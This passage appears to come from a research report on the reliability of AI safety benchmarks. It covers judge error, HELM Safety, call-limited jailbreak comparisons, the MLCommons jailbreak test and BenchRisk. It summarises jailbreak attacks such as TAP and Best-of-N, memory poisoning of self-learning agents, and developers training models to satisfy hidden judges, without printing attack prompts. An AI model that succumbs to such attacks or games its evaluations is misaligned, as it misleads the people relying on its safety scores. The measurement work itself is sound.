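Timing gives some reason to doubt that aggregator sites were the main influence on research topics. In Silva's data, the number of safety papers rose from 160 in 2023 to 580 in 2024. Papers with Code had been open since 2018, so it can't by itself explain a sudden change, though it may have amplified one. Silva links the new mix of topics to the spread of chat models, which made jailbreaks a practical problem. HarmBench, which also appeared in 2024, may have drawn researchers to the topic, or it may have come from the same interest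 that produced the other papers.

Ease of measurement can affect which topics researchers choose, whether or not a site ranks the results, because harder topics take much more work. A student can run a fixed set of prompts through a model and have a classifier judge the replies in an afternoon, while a study of real users takes months. *Between Rigor and Reality* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with five people who had built safety benchmarks. One, who worked on mental health, needed group training sessions and several rounds of labelling before the experts agreed well enough, and said even clinical psychiatrists struggle to agree on what counts as harm.

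The effect on funding is harder to assess. Ren and colleagues suggest that some researchers present capabilities work as safety work to win grants, and that popular benchmarks influence where money goes, but they give no data for either claim. Funders can also influence benchmarks, as with the US government's early benchmarks, where the funder was responsible for both the research and the rankings. The effects of prizes are especially hard to separate from those of leaderboards because a contest offers both money and a ranking.

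Peer reviewers may also push authors towards benchmarks. Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues (2025), in *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process*, studied reviews from a leading machine learning conference in 2024 and 2025. For a sample of 4,000 papers, they had a language model label the strengths and weaknesses that reviewers named, then estimated how strongly each label was related to the reviewer's rating. Complaints about novelty had the strongest relationship (0.47), followed by complaints about experiments (0.32). Reviewers who criticised the experiments usually said that a paper had weak baselines or too few datasets.

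Demands for stronger baselines favour topics where earlier scores are easy to find, as they are on aggregator sites. But requests for more datasets push authors to test more widely, and requests for novelty discourage small changes to the leading method. Complaints about results, a category that included marginal gains, were not among the study's 11 strongest factors. The study covers machine learning in general and finds only correlations. The labels also added little, because the length of reviewers' comments predicted ratings almost as well without them.

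Authors behave as if top scores matter. *State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence* (Oh, 2026), which tested how fragile a model's lead can be, found that more than 30% of abstracts at a major AI conference mention the state of the art. In more than half of its comparisons between leading models, the lead failed at least one of the three tests. On MMLU, leads were most fragile among the top ten models, where authors make these claims. Some of the effort to reach first place may therefore go into differences that another choice of tasks would erase.

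According to *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), corporate safety research from 2020 to March 2025 concentrated on testing and alignment, and little of it covered risks that appear after release. Companies have the best records of how people use their models. If they publish little about that use, outsiders may turn to public benchmarks because they have nothing else to study.

Public scores may matter less inside the companies. The industry researchers Li and colleagues interviewed said they based decisions on internal red-teaming, user logs and feedback rather than on published benchmarks. One thought that companies often publicise safety benchmarks as part of a "PR campaign". Another had put a benchmark on Hugging Face and presented it at a conference, but never learned whether anyone used it, and so lost the incentive to maintain it. Five people recruited mainly through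 the team's own contacts can't represent the field, but their accounts suggest that top scores may have more influence on academic research and marketing than on the tests companies use to decide whether to release a model.

### Data that could separate the causes

These explanations predict different things, and many of the records needed to test them are public.

| Possible cause | What should happen if it matters | Where to look |
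|---|---|---|
| A listing on an aggregator site | Work on a benchmark speeds up after a site lists it | Dated copies of the site |
| Ease of measurement | Work speeds up once a cheap judge is available, even without a listing | Release dates and running costs of judges |
| Funding and prizes | Work follows calls for proposals, mostly from teams that won money | Grant records and acknowledgements |
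| Reviewers' demands | Authors add a benchmark after a reviewer asks for it | Public reviews and successive drafts |
| Companies' reporting | Outside papers adopt a benchmark after companies start to report it | Reports that accompany new models |

Reviewers' demands may be the easiest to study. ICLR publishes its reviews, including those of rejected papers, and keeps earlier versions of each submission. Researchers could count how often reviewers ask for a particular safety benchmark, then check whether the authors added it. If such requests became more common after a site listed the benchmark, the site could be influencing research through reviewers.

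To separate the effect of a listing from that of the benchmark itself, a study needs benchmarks that a site listed some time after their release. *A Causal Inference Approach for Quantifying Research Impact* (2025) offers a suitable method, a before-and-after comparison like the one suggested for the closure of Papers with Code. It estimates how the arrival of a new technical topic affects citations, but the same approach could count papers. Suppose the monthly numbers look like this:

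| | Before release | After release, before listing | After listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers on the benchmark's topic | 4 | 8 | 10 |
| Papers on similar topics without a new benchmark | 4 | 6 | 7.5 |

effect of release = (8 ÷ 4) ÷ (6 ÷ 4) = 1.33

effect of listing = (10 ÷ 8) ÷ (7.5 ÷ 6) = 1.00

In this invented case, the benchmark led to about a third more papers than expected, and the listing led to no extra papers, even though the topic kept growing afterward. A critic who looked only at the rise from 8 to 10 would have blamed the site for it.

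Real results would be harder to interpret, because sites may tend to list benchmarks that are already becoming popular. In *Twin Papers*, Sato, Yamada and Kashima (2022) propose finding closer comparisons by pairing papers that cite each other, since these are often parallel work on similar topics by people in similar communities. A study could look for pairs of safety benchmarks whose papers cite each other, where a site listed only one, and count how many later papers used each. There may be few such pairs, and the site may have had a reason to prefer the one it listed.

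All of these methods rely on published papers, so they miss ideas that researchers drop because the work would never produce a table of scores. Investigators could ask researchers which safety projects they abandoned and why, and rejected grant applications would show some of the work they had wanted to do.

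## Whether fuller records and shared tests would solve the problem

Safety scores could become more reliable before anyone knows how much aggregator sites influence research. The three main ways to try this are to publish more detail with each score, run every model through the same test, or stop ranking results against each other when they don't measure the same thing. All three have drawbacks, and fuller records can conflict with shared tests, because details that help a reader interpret a score can also help a developer cheat.

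### Recording more

In their analysis of attack success rates, Chouldechova and colleagues advise testers to define what they are measuring, choose quantities that can be compared, and check that answering each request would be harmful. They also recommend reporting the judge's errors separately for each target model and attack. Where those errors differ a lot, statisticians already have methods for correcting the scores.

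Reporting judge errors this way takes a lot of human work. A test with 8 models and 11 attacks has 88 combinations, so labelling 100 replies for each would take 8,800 human verdicts. Even then, if half of the 100 replies for a combination were harmful and the judge caught 80% of those, its measured recall for that combination would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. Testers have to plan for this from the start, because they can rarely correct a score later without very detailed logs.

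Barrios and Barrios propose a record for the benchmark itself. In *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (Barrios and Barrios, 2026), they examine six benchmarks of situational safety, which test whether a model can tell a safe scene from a dangerous one. Someone who asks for the best camera settings for moving trains may be standing safely above a rail yard or on the track. A model could score well on such a test without looking at the scene, so their Benchmark Card has seven fields that show what else might explain a good score. The card for MSSBench chat, the benchmark that includes the train example, looks like this:

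| Field | Result for MSSBench chat |
|---|---|
| Can the image file alone predict the label? | Yes, image size is right 82.3% of the time |
| Can the request alone predict it? | No, because both scenes in a pair have the same request |
| Do the files give the answer away? | Yes, through image size |
| How much do a model's scores depend on the situation, apart from the label? | 27% of the remaining variation |
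| Do models rank scenes better than they label them? | 12 of 14 do |
| Does automatic correction of a model's threshold still work when unsafe scenes are rare? | Much less well: it recovers 31% of the possible gain, compared with 66% when half the scenes are unsafe |
| Is there a subset without the known shortcuts? | Yes, 88 pairs |

The unsafe images were usually larger than the safe ones. A rule that labeled any image with a side longer than 640 pixels unsafe tied with two of seven commercial models and beat four, and only Claude Opus 5.5 did better, at 88.4%. On the corrected subset, the rule did no better than chance, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored 92.0%. Recording the judge and threshold would not have revealed this flaw, because it was in the benchmark's own files.

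The card also separates two reasons why a model might label a dangerous scene safe. Qwen3.5-2B, a small open model, put the probability of danger at 8.5% for the rail yard and 26.9% for the track. It ranked the scenes correctly but labelled both safe because neither figure reached 50%. A lower threshold would have corrected the track's label, but a model that couldn't tell the scenes apart would need to get better at recognising danger. Even a correct label doesn't guarantee a safe answer. When the researchers asked the question without a safety instruction, neither Qwen3.5-2B nor a second model, which had labelled the track unsafe, mentioned the danger.

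Checking image files takes little work, but several fields on the cards require running many models. Barrios and Barrios filled in all six cards themselves, using 14 open models, and released the script. The cards don't describe how a particular score was judged, so a jailbreak result would still need its own record.

The main objection to fuller records is that they may only show that two scores can't be compared. Stanford AIMS Lab's notes on HELM Safety, Stanford's safety leaderboard, illustrate this. The lab's *SimpleSafetyTests* says that HELM runs that benchmark without a system prompt, unlike the original evaluation. The lab's *XSTest* describes a test of whether models refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous. That test's original evaluation used two human annotators and GPT-4 as judges, with a four-level scale. The lab's *Anthropic Red Team* explains that HELM turned old transcripts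 of people attacking a model into a fixed set of test items. HELM also runs HarmBench without the original attacks, so four benchmark names each refer to two different tests. Although readers can't use the notes to convert scores between versions, the notes can keep them from comparing those scores.

Even a short label helps. In Wizwand's *Safety Evaluation on XSTest*, many rows are labeled "Evaluation Source=HELM", so a reader knows where to look up the judge. The top entry, "Base", scores 98.4 but has no such label, so its half-point lead over the best HELM result may come from a difference between the tests.

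### HELM Safety

HELM Safety avoids mixing results from different sources by testing every model itself. When Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) introduced *HELM Safety*, they cited a survey of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, only 12 of which had been used to evaluate leading models by March 2024. The first version ran 24 models on five benchmarks. The bias test BBQ is multiple choice and needs no judge model, while the other four were scored by averaging the ratings from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B.

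The team chose these two partly because other models refused to grade some replies. Claude 3.5 Sonnet graded only 72.8% of the model DBRX's replies to HarmBench, and it tended to refuse the more harmful ones. Leaving out the ungraded replies would probably have made DBRX look safer than it was.

A shared procedure also gives every model the same judges, along with any faults those judges have. Both of HELM's judges were among the 24 models they graded, so they may have favoured their own answers. Averaging the two judges' scores limits the influence of either one but doesn't remove mistakes they share.

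The ranking also depends on which test procedure everyone uses. Kaiyom and colleagues reran HarmBench on nine models with attack text added to the requests. Scores fell by 25.9% on average. GPT-4 Turbo dropped from third place to sixth, and the smaller of two Llama 3 models rose from sixth to third. The team says HELM Safety can't certify any model as safe, because it doesn't cover every risk or examine each one in enough depth.

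Someone also has to keep running the tests. Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)* says the project entered maintenance mode on 1 June 2026. According to systems-analysis.ru's *HELM Benchmark*, the existing leaderboards will stay online and volunteers will maintain the software, but Stanford no longer plans to add evaluations. Newer models may therefore never appear in the table. Stanford AIMS also marks all four HELM tests described above as saturated, meaning they no longer separate the best models well.

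### Equal calls to the target

Attacks are harder to standardise than models because they use such different resources. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives every attack the same maximum number of calls, K, to the target model. Each reply counts as one call, and testing on a request stops at the first success. The score is therefore a best-of-K rate, the share of requests on which the attack succeeds within K calls.

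They chose calls as the limit because every attack on a closed model requires them, companies cap and monitor them, and anyone running the test can count them. Computing power would be less practical because outsiders can't measure how much a closed model uses.

The team tested 11 attacks on five models with 200 HarmBench requests and up to 100 calls per request. On Llama 3.1 8B, the attack TAP led Best-of-N by 60.5% to 43.5% after five calls, but Best-of-N led by 96.0% to 91.5% after 100. On GPT-4o, TAP led by 85.0% to 54.5% after 100 calls. No single ranking therefore fits the results even under shared conditions, and He and colleagues publish curves showing how each attack's success rate grows with the number of calls.

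Some attacks also use a second language model to write their prompts, and a limit on calls to the target doesn't cover calls to that model. He and colleagues count the two kinds of calls separately. One of these attacks, ReNeLLM, succeeded on 98.7% of requests with an average of only 3.9 calls to the target, but it made heavy use of the second model. No attack that used a second model needed the fewest calls to both models at every level of success.

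The shared limit also leaves the choice of judge open, and the judge's false alarms still add up over 100 calls. The main comparison used Llama Guard 4 as its judge. He et al. then tested their own attack, which reached 85% on GPT-5 within 20 calls, but for that test they used GPT-4o and counted only responses it gave the top grade as successes. A site that copied the 85% into the main table would mix two measures from the same paper.

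Based on the published averages, the eight attacks that could use all 100 calls made about 377,000 calls to the target models on these requests alone. A research team testing mostly open models could manage that, but a site keeping such a table up to date would have to pay for more calls with each new model.

### The MLCommons jailbreak test

The most complete attempt at a single procedure comes from MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops shared AI benchmarks. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, tested eight open-weight models with 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of 11 types of harm. They sent each request to every model as written, then again after changing it with known jailbreaks. They implemented 12 attacks but left one out of the results because the judge couldn't handle its replies. The main measure is the resilience gap:

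resilience gap = share of safe replies without attacks − share of safe replies under attack

Under jailbreak attack, the overall share of unsafe replies rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. For violent crime it rose from 1.56% to 16.67%, while for sexual content it fell from 20.31% to 17.67%. Three models seemed safer under attack, but the results don't show whether they recognised the jailbreaks, failed to understand them, or gave replies that the judge misclassified.

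The judge, a group of language models, gives each reply two grades from 0 to 2, one for whether it presents the harmful act as acceptable and one for whether it gives practical help. For most types of harm, a reply counts as unsafe if either grade is 2. To check the judge, people labelled 859 replies. Nine reviewers agreed closely on whether the first 40 were unsafe, and one person labelled each of the rest. The judge missed 16.4% of the unsafe replies and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones.

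That second error rate can't apply to the benchmark as a whole. If the judge flagged 37.9% of all safe replies and most of the unsafe ones, it would label at least 37.9% of replies unsafe, but it labelled only 18.65% unsafe under attack. The 859 labelled replies were probably harder to judge than those in the full test. The judge's error rates on the full test are therefore unknown, and they can greatly affect the measured gap. Suppose 90% of replies are safe both with and without attacks, but the attacks make replies harder to judge and raise the false alarm rate from 2% to 10%. The measured gap would then be 7.2 points, almost the same as the published one, even though no model had become less safe.

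MLCommons tries to limit the effect of such errors by grading models relative to a reference model:

relative score = model's unsafe rate ÷ reference model's unsafe rate

A relative score between 0.5 and 1.5 earns the grade "Good", and a score from 1.5 to just under 3 earns "Fair". But dividing one score by another doesn't cancel false alarms. Suppose the judge catches 83.6% of unsafe replies and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones:

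| | True unsafe rate | Measured unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 5% | 13.7% |
| Other model | 10% | 17.4% |
| Relative score | 2.0 (Fair) | 1.27 (Good) |

The other model is twice as unsafe as the reference but gets the same grade. Maple and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's errors may not cancel out evenly and say readers shouldn't treat the unsafe rates as precise.

Running everything in one place does make faults easier to find. The team found that it had used Qwen 2.5 7B, one of the tested models, to create prompts for an attack, which may have made that model look worse than it should. It also could not reproduce some papers' published attack success rates, partly because those papers defined success differently. The team warns against comparing its gap with the 19.8-point gap in version 0.5, because the models, requests, attacks and judge have all changed. A site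 that listed both figures under "MLCommons" would make models appear to have become much safer.

MLCommons keeps part of the record secret. It publishes the scoring rules and the judge's error rates, but not the exact attacks, the altered prompts, the models that make up the judge, or its thresholds. With those details, attackers could copy the jailbreaks and developers could train their models to satisfy the judge. Approved reviewers can see the full evidence, and a member organisation has already reviewed the attacks, but everyone else has to trust them.

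The test also leaves out closed models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, partly because their terms of service may forbid this kind of testing.

### Refusing to rank

A site can list the results of two tests that measure different things without ranking them. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) take this approach in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey of research on AI agents that save memories, skills or rules from past tasks and use them later. An attacker may plant something harmful in one session that affects the agent only in a later one, and researchers count success at different points in this process.

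In one benchmark covered by the survey, researchers tested 21 configurations of agents that learned from their tasks. All 21 stored something unsafe, 19 later retrieved it, and 15 caused harm in a new session. The failure rate could be 100%, 90% or 71%, depending on which of these events is counted. Chen and colleagues conclude that rates based on different events "do not support a shared leaderboard". They say two rates are comparable only if they cover the same opportunities for failure, the same stage and the same outcome.

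The survey still reports numbers, but it only compares results from the same paper. In one study, a defence called MAPLE-Guard cut the attack success rate on a memory test from 38.2% to 0.9%. Because both figures come from the same test, they give some evidence about the defence, but they don't show whether it is better than a defence tested elsewhere. Instead of a ranking, the survey has a table of benchmarks with a column for what each one counts. The table takes little work to produce, but it doesn't show readers which agent is safest.

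A table of 20 results allows 190 comparisons between pairs, but only 30 remain if the results fall into five groups of four and test conditions match only within each group.

Commercial sites have little reason to accept gaps in their results. They compete for visitors, and many people will probably prefer a site that names a winner to one that explains why it can't. The organisations that have accepted gaps have other aims. The non-profit Future of Life Institute reproduces HELM Safety scores for leading AI companies in *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (Future of Life Institute, 2025). Its table lists models from Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud as "Model not evaluated" because HELM had no results for them. It also gives the HELM version, the retrieval date and the score for each of the five benchmarks, so readers can see that Grok 4's average of 0.84 includes a HarmBench score of only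 0.40.

MLCommons is also withholding its figures for each model on each type of harm until it can give margins of error. A consortium can wait, but an aggregator site that left out every score without a margin of error would have very little to list.

### Ranking the benchmarks

A site could instead keep its rankings and tell readers how far to trust each benchmark. McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, offer a way to do this called BenchRisk. They list 57 ways in which a benchmark could mislead someone making a decision, and 196 precautions against them. A benchmark earns points for each precaution:

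points = (severity × likelihood) before the precaution − (severity × likelihood) after it

For example, developers may be able to run a test as often as they like and train their models to pass it. BenchRisk gives this problem a severity of 0.8 and a starting likelihood of 1. Restricting access lowers the likelihood to 0.3, so this measure earns (0.8 × 1) − (0.8 × 0.3) = 0.56 points. Experts chose these values by judgement, not from data on how often benchmarks fail.

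The points add up to scores in five areas, and the average of those scores determines how 26 benchmarks rank. This ranking has many of the weaknesses of other leaderboards. WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, is third by average score but joint 18th by the score in its weakest area. When five reviewers scored BBQ separately, they all agreed on only 117 of the 196 precautions. In future, benchmark creators will be able to enter their own scores without providing evidence. McGregor and colleagues argue that creators know their own tests best, but creators also have the most to gain from a high score.

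BenchRisk ranked AILuminate, MLCommons's safety benchmark, first. McGregor helped write both, as well as the MLCommons jailbreak paper, which cites BenchRisk in support of keeping test material private. The assessment is therefore not independent, though it could still be correct.

BenchRisk scores benchmarks higher for keeping their questions and judges private, because this makes them harder to train against. BetterBench, an older checklist, scores them higher for making their data available. McGregor and colleagues found no significant relationship between the two sets of scores, which they attribute to the tools' different purposes. Researchers need open data to build on one another's work, while people choosing a model need a test that developers haven't seen in advance. BenchRisk is probably more useful as a list of things to check than as a ranking, since a single score doesn't show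 which of these needs a benchmark serves.

### The least a site should show

A site could do much better without adopting a shared test or publishing every detail. Suppose a paper reports an attack success rate of 24%. The entries below are invented, but they include the minimum a reader would need to interpret that number:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Result | 48 successes in 200 requests |
| What counts as success | A reply that gives usable help with the harmful request |
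| Requests | A named and dated set, with a link |
| Target model | Exact version, no system prompt, temperature 0, tested on 3 November 2026 |
| Attack and tries | Named attack, one reply per request |
| Judge and threshold | Named judge and version, score of 0.5 or more |
| Human check | 36 of the 48 flagged replies were harmful, as were 2 of a random 50 from the other 152 |
| Who ran the test | The attack's developers |

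Most of these entries would fit Every Eval Ever's format. If the testers need to keep the judge secret, the site can write "withheld" and still publish the human check. If the paper doesn't name a judge, the site should write "not reported" so that readers don't assume the name was deliberately withheld.

The human check took 98 verdicts and makes it possible to correct the score. The sample suggests that the judge missed about 6 harmful replies among the 152 it passed:

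corrected rate = (36 + 152 × 2 ÷ 50) ÷ 200 = 21%

Two harmful replies in a sample of 50 give a rough estimate. Allowing for sampling error, the corrected rate could be anywhere from about 18% to 28%.

Suppose the site receives two more results. One is a rate of 31% for another attack on the same model, with up to ten tries per request. The site should put it in a separate table because it measures something different. The other is a rate of 18% for the original attack on a second model, under otherwise identical conditions. The site can list this result beside the 24%, but it shouldn't call the second model safer. With 200 requests each, the difference of 6 percentage points has a margin of error of about 8 points, even before allowing for the judge's mistakes. People would also need to check a sample of the second model's replies, because the judge may make different mistakes on them.
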